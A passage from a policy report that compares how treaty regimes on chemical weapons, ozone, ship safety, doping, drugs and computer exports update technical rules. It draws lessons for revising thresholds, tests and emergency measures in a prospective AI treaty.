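Suppose climate teams raised an average of 6.5 issues, with a variance of about the same size, as is typical of simple random counts. To detect a difference of 0.3 issues, the secretariat would need 16 × 6.5 ÷ 0.3², or about 1,150 reviews in each group. Reviews under the Paris Agreement had used just over forty teams by September 2025. With two groups of twenty, the secretariat could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.3 issues, or 35%.

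An experiment designed to test rotation could do better. The organisers could give several panels of experts the same evidence about a set of AI models and ask which ones a proposed threshold should cover. They would score the answers against the results of more thorough tests, which the panels would not see. They would then replace none, a third or all of each panel's members at random, and repeat the exercise a few months later with newer models and a threshold that had stopped working without any obvious sign. The main aim would be to see which panels noticed the failure.

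The design could also separate rotation from selection, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. Governments would nominate half the new members, and the organisers would draw the other half by lot from a roster. Some panels would publish each member's views by name, while others would keep them confidential. AI suits this kind of test unusually well because the field moves fast enough for the organisers to see within a year or so which panels were right.

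## How an expert finding becomes a binding rule

An expert panel that finds a threshold no longer works can only report it. To change the threshold, states have to adopt a new one through a procedure in the treaty. That procedure determines who can propose the change, who can block it, which states it binds and how soon it takes effect.

### Five routes

Treaty drafters can choose from at least five routes. The table lists them roughly from slowest to fastest, with examples from treaties on chemical weapons, safety at sea and the ozone layer.

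| Route | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can opt out | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification (chemical weapons, main text) | Any party | A special conference, with a majority of all parties in favour and none against | Nobody, though a single vote against defeats it | 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it |
| Simplified change to a technical annex (chemical weapons, lists of chemicals) | Any party | The Executive Council recommends, and the annual conference decides if any party objects | Nobody | Normally 180 days after formal notice |
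| Tacit acceptance (safety at sea, technical chapters) | Any party | Two thirds of the governments voting in a committee, unless enough governments object afterwards | Any party that objects in time | Usually 18 to 24 months after adoption |
| Majority decision that binds all parties (ozone, existing controls) | Any party | All parties by consensus, or two thirds of those voting as a last resort | Nobody | Normally six months after formal notice |
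| Decision by a technical body | The body, or a party that asks it to act | The body's members | Depends on the treaty | On a date the body sets |

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how hard the first route can be. A state that wants to amend the main text needs a third of the parties to support a special conference. At least 97 of the 193 parties must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment. Each extra vote in favour therefore adds a government that can hold up the amendment. Once in force, it binds all the parties, including those that abstained.

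Governments seldom give a technical body the final say on rules that matter to them, though the yearly update of the list of substances banned in sport comes fairly close. In an AI treaty, replacing a test would probably be the easiest decision to delegate. When models saturated a test, as they did the hardest part of FrontierMath, the experts could substitute another of similar difficulty without asking a hundred governments. The states would still need to tell them what the test should detect, because a harder test with the same pass mark would quietly loosen the rule.

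### Ozone: adjustments and amendments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1990, its parties have had to reassess those limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, tracks the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines what could replace the controlled chemicals.

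TEAP has about 20 members and five standing committees, on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression. When the parties ask a question that needs other expertise, TEAP can set up a task force of its own members, committee members and outside specialists. Task forces generally last no more than a year, and the parties must approve any that run longer. In 2023, for example, the parties asked for a report on managing refrigerants from production to disposal, and a task force delivered it in time for their working group in July 2024 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2024). The task force design for AI is very similar.

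Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, TEAP gives technical recommendations only on request and "does not recommend policy". It can report that a new coolant works and what it costs, but a government has to propose phasing out the old one sooner. TEAP may add comments to its committees' reports but must forward them unchanged apart from agreed corrections, so it can't weaken their findings.

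The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than the UN AI Panel's. Members declare their interests every year, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations online, as in its *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*. A member with a conflict may have to leave the discussion but can still answer colleagues' questions.

The procedure after the experts report depends on the kind of change a government proposes. *Article 2* of the Montreal Protocol (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) allows the parties to "adjust" controls on substances the protocol already covers, for instance by cutting production further or sooner. The Secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided it includes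 a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the UN circulates the decision.

The requirement for a majority in each group can block an adjustment that has two thirds of the overall vote. If 150 parties vote and 100 of them are developing countries, those 100 could reach two thirds by themselves, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 26 of the other 50 supported it.

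Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken effect fairly quickly, in two cases about eight months after adoption. The parties adopted one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted another in Vienna in December 1995, and it took effect in August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

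Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify. At their November 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, while the amendment first needed 20 ratifications, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

The amendment adopted in Kigali in 2016 shows that a new rule can leave some parties unbound for years. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The parties began formal talks on HFCs in 2009. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, and 160 parties had ratified it by July 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 July 2024* (2024). The other 38 of the protocol's 198 parties were still not bound, almost eight years after the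 amendment was adopted.

An AI treaty with the same division would let the parties lower a computing threshold by adjustment. But if the treaty covered only single models, a rule on groups of cooperating agents would need an amendment. That rule would have been the most urgent change after the Hugging Face break-in, yet it would have had to go through the slower amendment process. Drafters could avoid this by defining the treaty's subject broadly at the start and allowing adjustments anywhere within it.

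The parties can also extend the quick route to more matters later. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, the Kigali amendment did this by allowing adjustments to the figures for how strongly certain substances warm the climate.

### Chemical weapons: from Salisbury to the lists

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can add a chemical to its lists by a quick route that doesn't require ratification. They first did so in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, according to Chemistry World.

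On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, led to a death. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the agent's use as a weapon, but its rules on declaring and inspecting chemicals didn't apply because the agent wasn't on the convention's lists.

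According to the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), the head of the OPCW asked the Scientific Advisory Board on 30 April to gather published chemical structures that might be related to these agents, check whether anyone had made them, and identify gaps in scientific knowledge. The document also gave states until the end of May to send information. Twelve board members volunteered for the work, according to Tang and Curty's *Scientific Advisory Board Briefing to States Parties* (2019). The members' report is dated 3 July, 64 days after the request.

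The experts identified several relevant families of chemicals and found no established peaceful use for them. They also found almost no toxicity data for some of them, and urged states to share what they had. They recommended only that the OPCW consider whether the lists needed to change, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019).

States then made two rival proposals:

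| Step | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018, two families | 29 November 2018, five groups |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended it on 14 January 2019 | Did not recommend it on 25 February 2019 |
| Objection to the Council's outcome | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
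| Revised proposal | None | 24 September 2019, four groups |
| Adoption by the conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council could not agree on Russia's fifth group, because some states doubted that its chemicals met the convention's criteria for the strictest list. Under the quick procedure, a Council recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the next annual conference decides. Without Russia's objection, the Novichok families could have joined the list in about October 2019, eight months earlier than they did.

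Russia revised its proposal after talks with the three Western states that summer, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). It dropped its opposition once the others had accepted its alternative, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Nobody asked to speak, and delegates applauded, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

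The experts had some influence on the outcome. Governments cited the board's report in their proposals, and the secretariat used it in its evaluations, according to the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019). The secretariat also arranged briefings for diplomats, who found drawings of the molecules easier to follow than the chemical names. But the board couldn't work out a compromise between the two proposals, as several states wanted, because only states may propose changes to the lists.

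That restriction probably protected the board by keeping it out of a bitter political dispute. It also forced the people who best understood the chemistry to watch diplomats argue about it for a year. An AI treaty might let its expert body submit its own proposal for states to vote on if no state had acted within, say, six months of a warning.

The change took 27 months from the attack to entry into force. The experts needed only about two of those months, so faster work by them would have made little difference. Earlier advice might have helped, since the board had already looked at chemicals of this kind in 2011, but the lists were not changed until after someone used one of these chemicals to attack people in an English city.

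This was also a fairly easy case. The secretariat believed that none of the proposed chemicals had industrial or commercial uses, so listing them would cost companies little. A lower AI threshold could impose new duties on some of the world's most valuable companies, which would give their governments far more reason to object. An eight-month delay caused by an objection could leave a new generation of models outside the rules.

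### Shipping: silence counts as consent

States adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic* disaster. SOLAS sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. The current version dates from 1974 and took effect in 1980, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

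The previous version, from 1960, had gone out of date because governments couldn't finish amending it. They adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received the required formal acceptance from two thirds of the parties, according to the IMO's *Conventions*. In practice, a government's failure to reply counted as a vote against.

The 1974 version reversed this for most of the technical rules. The procedure appears in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2004), and it has five steps:

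1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee, in which every party may take part, adopts it by two thirds of those voting.
3. Governments have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee decides so.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
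5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

A government that does not object to an amendment is now treated as accepting it. Published resolutions give the deadline for objections and the date of effect in advance. One set of amendments to the rules on life-saving equipment, published by the UK government (2020), gave governments until 1 July 2015 to object and set 1 January 2016 as the date of effect.

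With the six months' notice, a shipping amendment needs at least two years from proposal to effect. An unopposed change to the chemical lists can take less than a year, since the convention allows 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before the change applies. Tacit acceptance therefore isn't always the faster route, but its advantage is that nobody has to wait for slow governments.

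A state that objects to an amendment isn't bound by it, but other governments no longer have to recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Inspectors in foreign ports can then refuse to rely on those certificates, which may harm the state's shipowners. A government can instead exempt itself from the amendment for up to a year, and other states must keep recognising its certificates during that time.

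The same pressure could work on AI companies that sell abroad. If a country rejected a new testing rule, others could stop recognising its safety certificates for AI models. But a ship eventually has to enter a foreign port, whereas a company or an army can run a model entirely at home. Certificates would also do little about a model that anyone can download.

The tonnage rule would be harder to copy. It makes sense for shipping, because an amendment that half the world's fleet ignored would achieve little. An AI treaty might use shares of computing power instead, but a country with more than half of the total could then block every change on its own. The ozone treaty once had a similar rule, which required the majority approving an adjustment to represent at least half the consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website shows that the parties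 replaced it with the two group majorities. A compromise for AI might be to block a change only if at least four states that together held half of the computing power objected.

Drafters would also have to decide whether amendments should apply to existing models. In shipping treaties, amendments on ship structure normally apply only to new ships, because rebuilding an old hull is expensive. A similar exemption for existing AI models would cost developers little and would matter less each year as people switched to newer models. But it would leave a gap if an old model turned out to be more dangerous than its developer had thought.

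### The objection that states never ratified the rule

All the faster routes can bind a state to a rule it never ratified. The IMO points out that ratification gives a government time to pass the necessary laws and meet its constitutional requirements before it takes on an obligation. The conference changed the chemical lists without this step, and the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that states had nothing further to ratify or accept.

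Suppose a parliament approves an AI treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Three years later, a conference lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ on the advice of experts unknown to the parliament. Companies in that country now have duties that no legislator voted for, and their government may have opposed the change.

The basic reply is that the parliament approved the procedure, knowing that the number could change and how. National parliaments similarly let ministries update lists of illegal drugs. But a parliament can't meaningfully consent to a procedure that allows almost any change, so the reply depends heavily on the safeguards.

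One safeguard is to limit what the quick route can change. In the chemical weapons treaty, it covers only administrative and technical matters in the annexes, and it can't change the provisions on challenge inspections, which one state can demand in another at short notice. SOLAS excludes its articles and its general chapter, and the ozone treaty excludes adding new substances. These limits work better for duties and powers than for numbers, because an AI threshold looks technical but determines which companies the treaty regulates.

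Drafters could also limit the size of each change, but they would have to choose the limit carefully. At the rate assumed earlier, with computing needs falling to a third each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover the same models. If the treaty allowed the parties only to halve the threshold each year, they could get no lower than 1.25 × 10²⁵, more than three times too high. A limit that reassured parliaments could therefore make the treaty fail gradually, as the threshold fell further behind the level needed.

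Opt-outs answer the objection most directly, because no state is bound against its will, but they are the most dangerous safeguard for AI. If the country with the leading developers opted out of a new threshold, the rule would not cover the models that prompted it. A temporary exemption like the one in shipping seems better, since it gives a government time to change its laws without creating a permanent gap.

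Even willing governments may need that time. Canada helped propose the Novichok change, which took effect for all parties in June 2020, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date it came into force for Canada. Although the delay may have been purely domestic, it suggests six months can be too short.

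A two-thirds majority requirement makes it harder for a narrow coalition to impose a rule, but it does little to protect a state that loses the vote. The ozone treaty's group majorities protect states better, because a government that dislikes a proposal can look for allies in its own group to help block it.

The last safeguard is review by the parties. In all three treaties, states make the final decision and experts only advise. A single state can also force the whole conference to consider a change to the chemical lists. This is a good answer to worries about rule by scientists, but diplomats represent governments, not parliaments. The notice periods help somewhat because they leave time for consultation at home. In August 2019, three months before the conference voted on the chemical lists, the US Commerce Department asked companies how the additions would affect them. An AI treaty could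 require governments to send each proposal to their parliaments during the notice period.

The most defensible arrangement for an AI treaty is probably to let a large majority of parties change thresholds and tests within set limits, allow temporary exemptions, and require ratification only for entirely new duties. This might still not satisfy the United States, which voted against a UN panel that can't even make recommendations. It would probably insist on a full opt-out, and the other parties would have to decide whether the treaty was worth having on those terms.

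### Why ozone is an easier case than AI

The ozone treaty's quick adjustments are an attractive model, but they depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's ozone-depleting substances, in plants that governments could find. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models too, but AI capabilities spread much faster. If training costs fell by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. By then, the parties might have to regulate hundreds of developers instead of five or ten.

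Experts can also measure ozone-depleting substances in the air, which gives them a check on what companies and governments report. TEAP (2024) compared its model of emissions of halon-1301, a gas used to put out fires, with estimates based on atmospheric measurements. It suggested that governments supply confidential data on emissions from the gas's production and its use as a raw material, and said the subject needed more work. An AI training run leaves no comparable trace, and although outsiders can look at electricity use or the location of computer chips, these reveal little about what a model can do.

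Substitutes greatly reduced the cost of accepting the ozone controls. A company that stopped selling one coolant could sell another. Farmers once used large amounts of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas, to treat soil before planting. For 2025, TEAP's experts received only one request for a critical-use exemption for the gas, in which Canada asked for less than three tonnes. The parties also have a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and a TEAP task force advises on how much money the fund needs.

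It's hard to find a substitute for dangerous AI capabilities. A model that knows enough biology to help design a vaccine may also know enough to help someone make a weapon, and a developer can't easily replace one kind of knowledge with another. The nearest substitute is the same model with better safeguards. Reliable safeguards would make tighter rules easier to accept, but the UN AI Panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards can't keep up with what the models can do.

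HFCs replaced some of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they also warm the climate, so the parties later had to limit them. The amendment limiting them took effect ten years after formal talks began. That pace was workable because the chemicals and their uses changed slowly. An AI treaty would need to use the quick route for its equivalent of a new substance, even though governments would find control over that change the hardest to give up.

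## How long a review takes, and which treaties do it faster

Before a new rule changes what anyone does, someone has to notice the threat, an organisation has to convene experts, and the experts have to study it. States then have to reach a decision, the decision has to take effect, and governments have to write it into national law. Unless some of these stages overlap, the delay is their sum:

total delay = noticing + convening + study + decision + entry into force + national implementation

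Speeding up a short stage of a review saves little time. When states added the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists, the whole process took 27 months, and the expert study took about two of them. Halving the study time would have shortened the process by less than 4%.

### Twenty months of chip sales

The OPCW announced its AI group in July 2024, and the group's report came out about 20 months later. The group held its first official meeting about nine months after the announcement, according to OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), and its mandate ended about nine months after that. The report followed two months later and is dated 3 March 2026 in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

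The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Over 20 months, it multiplies by 2^(20/9), or about 4.7. It would have doubled before the group first met in full, doubled again while the group worked, and risen by another sixth before anyone outside could read the result.

If a team had been ready in July 2024, the same study and publication would have taken 11 months, and growth over that time would have been about 2.3-fold. A standing roster could therefore have saved more time than faster writing. Chip sales are only a rough guide because they measure the computing power companies add, not what their models can do with it. The pace also varies from year to year. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would have grown about 20-fold in 20 months.

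None of those 20 months was spent changing a rule. Three other systems, which cover sports doping, illegal drugs and computer exports, regularly change their rules.

### The doping list

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments run together, issues a new list of banned substances and methods every year. Its science director, Olivier Rabin, described the calendar in *An explanation of how the World Anti-Doping Agency decides* (2016):

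- January: an expert group discusses problems with the list that has just taken effect.
- April: the group drafts the next list at a two-day meeting.
- Late April to July: sports federations, national agencies and laboratories comment on the draft.
- Late August: the group meets for two more days to consider the comments, and a separate medical committee then reviews the text.
- September: WADA's Executive Committee approves the list.
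- 1 October: the deadline for publication.
- 1 January: the new list takes effect.

Nobody has to ask for a review or negotiate its terms of reference, so convening the experts takes almost no time. They include sports doctors, toxicologists, pharmacologists and laboratory specialists. Members of the medical committee serve renewable three-year terms, which Rabin said lets WADA bring in "new blood". According to World Rugby's *Reminder*, WADA can ban a substance only if it finds that the substance meets at least two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can harm athletes' health, and it violates the spirit of sport.

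The list also applies to governments through the UNESCO convention against doping, which includes it as an annex. Under the convention's text on Overheid.nl (2012), a Dutch government website, states have 45 days after UNESCO notifies them of a new list to object. The list is rejected only if two thirds of them object, which would take 127 states in a treaty with 190 parties. Otherwise, it takes effect 45 days after a second notice, except for states that have opted out. If WADA published the list on 1 October and UNESCO sent both notices without delay, the annex could change on 30 December, just before the list took effect in sport.

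WADA's Prohibited List avoids this delay because it already binds every organisation that has signed WADA's code. An AI treaty could copy the arrangement by having companies sign a technical code directly. But an AI company might lose very little by leaving, whereas a sports federation that leaves risks losing its place at the Olympics.

Even with this calendar, a ban on a new substance can take about 20 months. This happens when the experts learn of the substance just after the April draft and don't add it in August. If they learn of it just before the draft, the ban can apply about eight months later. The average is 14 months. Over that time, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter would nearly triple.

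A yearly date also doesn't force anyone to decide. WADA monitored the painkiller tramadol for years before approving a ban in September 2022. The ban began in January 2024, according to Sport Ireland's *Prohibited List 2024*, fifteen months after approval instead of the usual three or four. Weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic will be monitored but not banned in 2027, according to Mile. A Minute.'s *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027* (2026). Longer monitoring may be the right choice for a medicine that many people need, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time.

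### Drug control

The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews substances for possible control under one of two UN treaties, the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs or the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances. WHO chooses the members for each meeting from a standing panel of experts, so it can match them to the agenda. The committee meets each autumn and recommends controls. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the recommendations the following March. Approval takes a simple majority of those voting under the 1961 convention and two thirds of the Commission's members under the 1971 convention.

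The committee met on 20–22 October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). In March 2026 the Commission followed its advice and placed two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid under control (WHO, 2026). The controls took effect on 29 May for the opioids and 25 November for the cannabinoid, according to UNODC. The dates differ because the opioids fall under the 1961 convention, where a decision applies as soon as a state receives notice of it, while the cannabinoid falls under the 1971 convention, which allows another 180 days.

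Going from committee to binding rule took about seven months for the opioids and 13 for the cannabinoid. Most of the delay came before the committee met, as countries had first reported one of the three substances in 2015 and another in 2021.

The same thing happened with hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a drug related to the active ingredient in cannabis. It appeared in 23 countries and territories in 2022 and later spread to 56, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of hexahydrocannabinol (HHC) and carisoprodol* (2025). International control took effect only in December 2025.

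The committee reviews too few substances to keep up. UNODC's warning system had recorded 1,300 new substances by March 2025 (UNODC, *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session*, 2025) and 1,444 a year later (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026). That is about 144 more in a year, or about 48 for each of the three substances that the Commission placed under international control in March 2026.

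The comparison exaggerates the problem, because WHO tries to pick the most harmful and persistent substances and many of the others never spread widely. Even so, new substances appear faster than the committee can review them. In 2024, countries reported 101 substances for the first time, according to UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025). The committee's October 2026 agenda had room for critical reviews of only five, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026). At that rate, reviewing one year's new substances would take about twenty years. A treaty body that assessed AI models one at a time would face a similar problem, because developers can modify a model before a committee can meet to review it.

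National governments can act before an international vote. The United States already controlled both opioids before the March 2026 vote, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks Input on Controlling Nasty New Synthetic Drugs Globally*. But governments can also take longer to make controls permanent. Decisions on four other opioids became binding on 9 June 2025, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025). The US order that made controls on two of them permanent took effect on 22 January 2026, more than seven months later.

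States could save several months by letting the experts decide, but show little interest in this. When the Commission discussed the review process in March 2026, Singapore reaffirmed the Commission's authority over the lists, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

### Limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a computing threshold in an AI treaty comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose export control lists have included a performance limit above which a computer normally needs an export licence. The lists cover weapons and civilian technology with military uses. Members (40 in 2006) agree on them by consensus, then control exports under their own laws. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and the lists aren't binding until governments adopt them.

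| Period | Performance limit |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) |
| From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Immediately before December 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| Agreed in December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| After several later increases | 29 weighted teraflops |

The limit rose 95-fold between 1998 and 2005, which shows that states can keep changing a number when they want to. The measure, MTOPS, was harder to fix. It counted simple operations that cheap chips could do very quickly, which could make a computer look twice as powerful for scientific work as it was. It also did not distinguish ordinary machines wired together from specialised "vector" supercomputers, which mattered more to the military. People had been suggesting replacements since 1999, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*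 (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports.

The new formula counts only high-precision calculations and weights vector processors at 0.9 and other processors at 0.3. A vector computer that can perform two trillion such calculations per second therefore scores 1.8 and needs a licence, while an ordinary computer of the same speed scores 0.6 and doesn't. An AI treaty could use a similar formula to give more weight to computing power used for riskier kinds of training.

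US departments assessed the problem in 2004, the United States proposed the 0.75 limit in April 2005, and the other members agreed that December. The US rule took effect on 24 April 2006. The international decision took eight months, but for about five years before that, people had known the measure was failing and governments had not agreed on a better one. An AI body should probably start work on a replacement for each test while the current one still works.

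National implementation also varied in speed. US law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the limit. For the 2005 change, the report went out within two months. After members raised the limit again in December 2009, the report took about fourteen months, until 7 February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. After another increase in December 2015, the report reached Congress the following June, according to vLex's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

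The precedent has a serious weakness, because the Wassenaar limits went up as computers improved and an AI threshold would have to go down. Raising the limits freed exporters from paperwork. US manufacturers wanted this and complained that the old controls only hurt their business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Lowering an AI threshold would bring more companies under the rules with each revision. A fourteen-month delay in tightening the rules would leave dangerous models uncovered, whereas the same delay in relaxing a control mostly costs exporters money.

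### Where each system loses time

| Stage | Doping list for 2026 | Synthetic cannabinoid, 2026 | New formula for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to formal study | Varies | Years | About 5 years |
| Expert study and consultation | January to August | A three-day meeting, after preparation | 2004 to April 2005 |
| Wait for a decision | A few weeks | Nearly 5 months | About 8 months |
| Decision to first effect | Nearly 4 months | More than 8 months | Over 4 months in the US |

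These delays need different remedies. Drug control most needs the capacity to review more substances, since even an instant vote would not have prevented HHC's early spread. The computer limit needed someone responsible for reporting that the measure had stopped working. WADA's process is already quick once it starts, so it could only be made faster by shortening the consultation or giving athletes less notice.

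### Fixed dates

A fixed review date may be the most useful thing an AI treaty could copy from WADA, because it removes the argument over whether to hold a review. It also lets laboratories, companies and governments plan their work. With yearly reviews, the average wait for the next decision is still six months. Meeting twice a year would cut that to three months, but it would also halve the time experts have to test each proposal.

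Deadlines sometimes force experts to decide on weak evidence. Rabin said that WADA receives requests to rule on substances with almost no scientific literature. The experts must extrapolate from similar compounds, or from studies of patients whose bodies differ from those of elite athletes. They do better when they have time. Studies of the cold remedy pseudoephedrine, for example, seemed to contradict one another until the experts noticed that only high doses improved performance. WADA ran its own studies and set a dose limit instead of a complete ban.

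Deadlines can also leave the wording unfinished. WADA published its 2026 list on 24 September 2025, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List*. UK Anti-Doping then updated its guidance in October and December as WADA clarified points such as the status of blood taken for research. These were small corrections, but a similar mistake in an AI threshold might leave a developer unsure whether it could legally start a billion-dollar training run.

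The public also has less time to scrutinize the recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026) invited comments on WHO's latest drug recommendations in late February 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's session began. By contrast, WADA allows three months for comments and receives more than 100 a year. An AI body that wanted shorter cycles could publish its evidence continuously, so that outsiders could study it before the draft came out.

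### Groups in place of lists

WADA's list names many banned substances, and in several categories it also bans others "with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Another clause bans any drug that the rest of the list doesn't address and that no government health authority has approved for human treatment. A chemist who invents a new steroid therefore can't gain a year's head start, because the ban applies before WADA has heard of the drug. This cuts the delay almost to zero, which faster committee work could not do.

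An AI treaty could do the same by covering any system that can carry out a listed kind of attack, whether that system is one model or a thousand cooperating agents.

The drawback is uncertainty about what the rule covers. Rabin said that when WADA treats a substance it hasn't named as banned, lawyers can ask how an athlete was supposed to know. The wording can also be too broad. For example, he said a ban on any "cholesterol based molecule" would prohibit steroids that the body produces naturally.

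The uncertainty would be worse for AI. A laboratory can compare two molecules, but experts may disagree about whether two models have similar abilities, and the answer can change when someone gives the older model better tools. A treaty could combine a broad definition with a list of named examples, and let developers ask for a ruling before they train a model. The experts would spend part of their time answering those requests, so the treaty would need to fund enough experts.

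### Emergency measures

Provisional measures allow a control to apply while experts are still studying the threat. Under the 1961 drug convention, the Commission can require states to control a substance provisionally before it makes a final decision. US law also lets the government ban a substance temporarily when it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third. WADA can also change its list outside the yearly cycle, according to UKAD's *What's banned in sport*.

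An AI treaty could let a small committee of states order extra safeguards on a type of agent within two weeks of an expert warning. Such a power might have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when the UN panel could only publish its conclusions.

More false alarms are the price. Suppose one in five new capabilities that worry the experts turns out to be dangerous, and the body restricts all five during the study. It will have restricted four harmless systems for each dangerous one. If *p* is the chance that a system is dangerous, and each restriction lasts equally long, the policy is worthwhile only if:

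harm prevented by restricting a dangerous system ÷ cost of restricting a harmless one > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If *p* is one in five, the harm prevented must be more than four times the cost. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much harder for one that writes misleading advertisements. Drafters could therefore reserve emergency powers for a short list of severe harms.

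Emergency decisions also get less scrutiny, and governments might use them against a rival's companies. Requiring support from states in more than one political group would help, as would publishing the experts' evidence within days. But some of that evidence may have to stay secret because it could help an attacker, which would make it harder for the affected company to challenge the order.

### Rules that expire

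An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a rule. This makes emergency powers easier to accept, because a government knows that a mistaken restriction will end even if nobody admits the mistake. It can also expose forgotten rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a US provision on export licences, which still used a figure of 500 MTOPS while the main computer limit kept rising.

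In international drug control, reviews can be too infrequent. In 2025 WHO completed its first critical review of coca leaf in more than thirty years, and it recommended no change to the leaf's status. That conclusion may well have been right, but coca growers had to wait decades for it.

Making every rule expire would overwhelm the reviewers. The drug committee had seven substances on its October 2026 agenda, including two medicines for preliminary review. If every listing expired after five years, a committee that reviewed seven a year could keep only 35 listings in force and would have no time for new drugs. An AI treaty should probably set expiry dates only for emergency measures and numerical thresholds, not for its basic duties.

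An expiry date can also cause a useful rule to lapse if states fail to agree on renewing it. A company that dislikes a threshold would only need to delay the vote. The treaty could keep the old threshold in force until a replacement was ready, but the experts would then be under less pressure to finish. Alternatively, the threshold could fall automatically each year unless the parties voted otherwise.

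Lowering the threshold automatically each year would stop inaction from weakening the rule, but drafters would have to guess the rate in advance. If the threshold fell to a third of its level each year while the compute needed to train an equally capable model only halved, after three years the threshold would be 1/27 of its original level when 1/8 would have been low enough. It would be more than three times too strict, and small developers with fairly harmless models might have to comply.

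An emergency measure also has to last until a permanent rule can replace it. Suppose an AI treaty's conference meets once a year and its decisions take effect six months later. An emergency measure adopted the day after a conference would need to last about 18 months. A six-month limit might reassure governments, but the measure would lapse about six months before the states met to vote on a permanent rule.

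## How states block, weaken or end expert review

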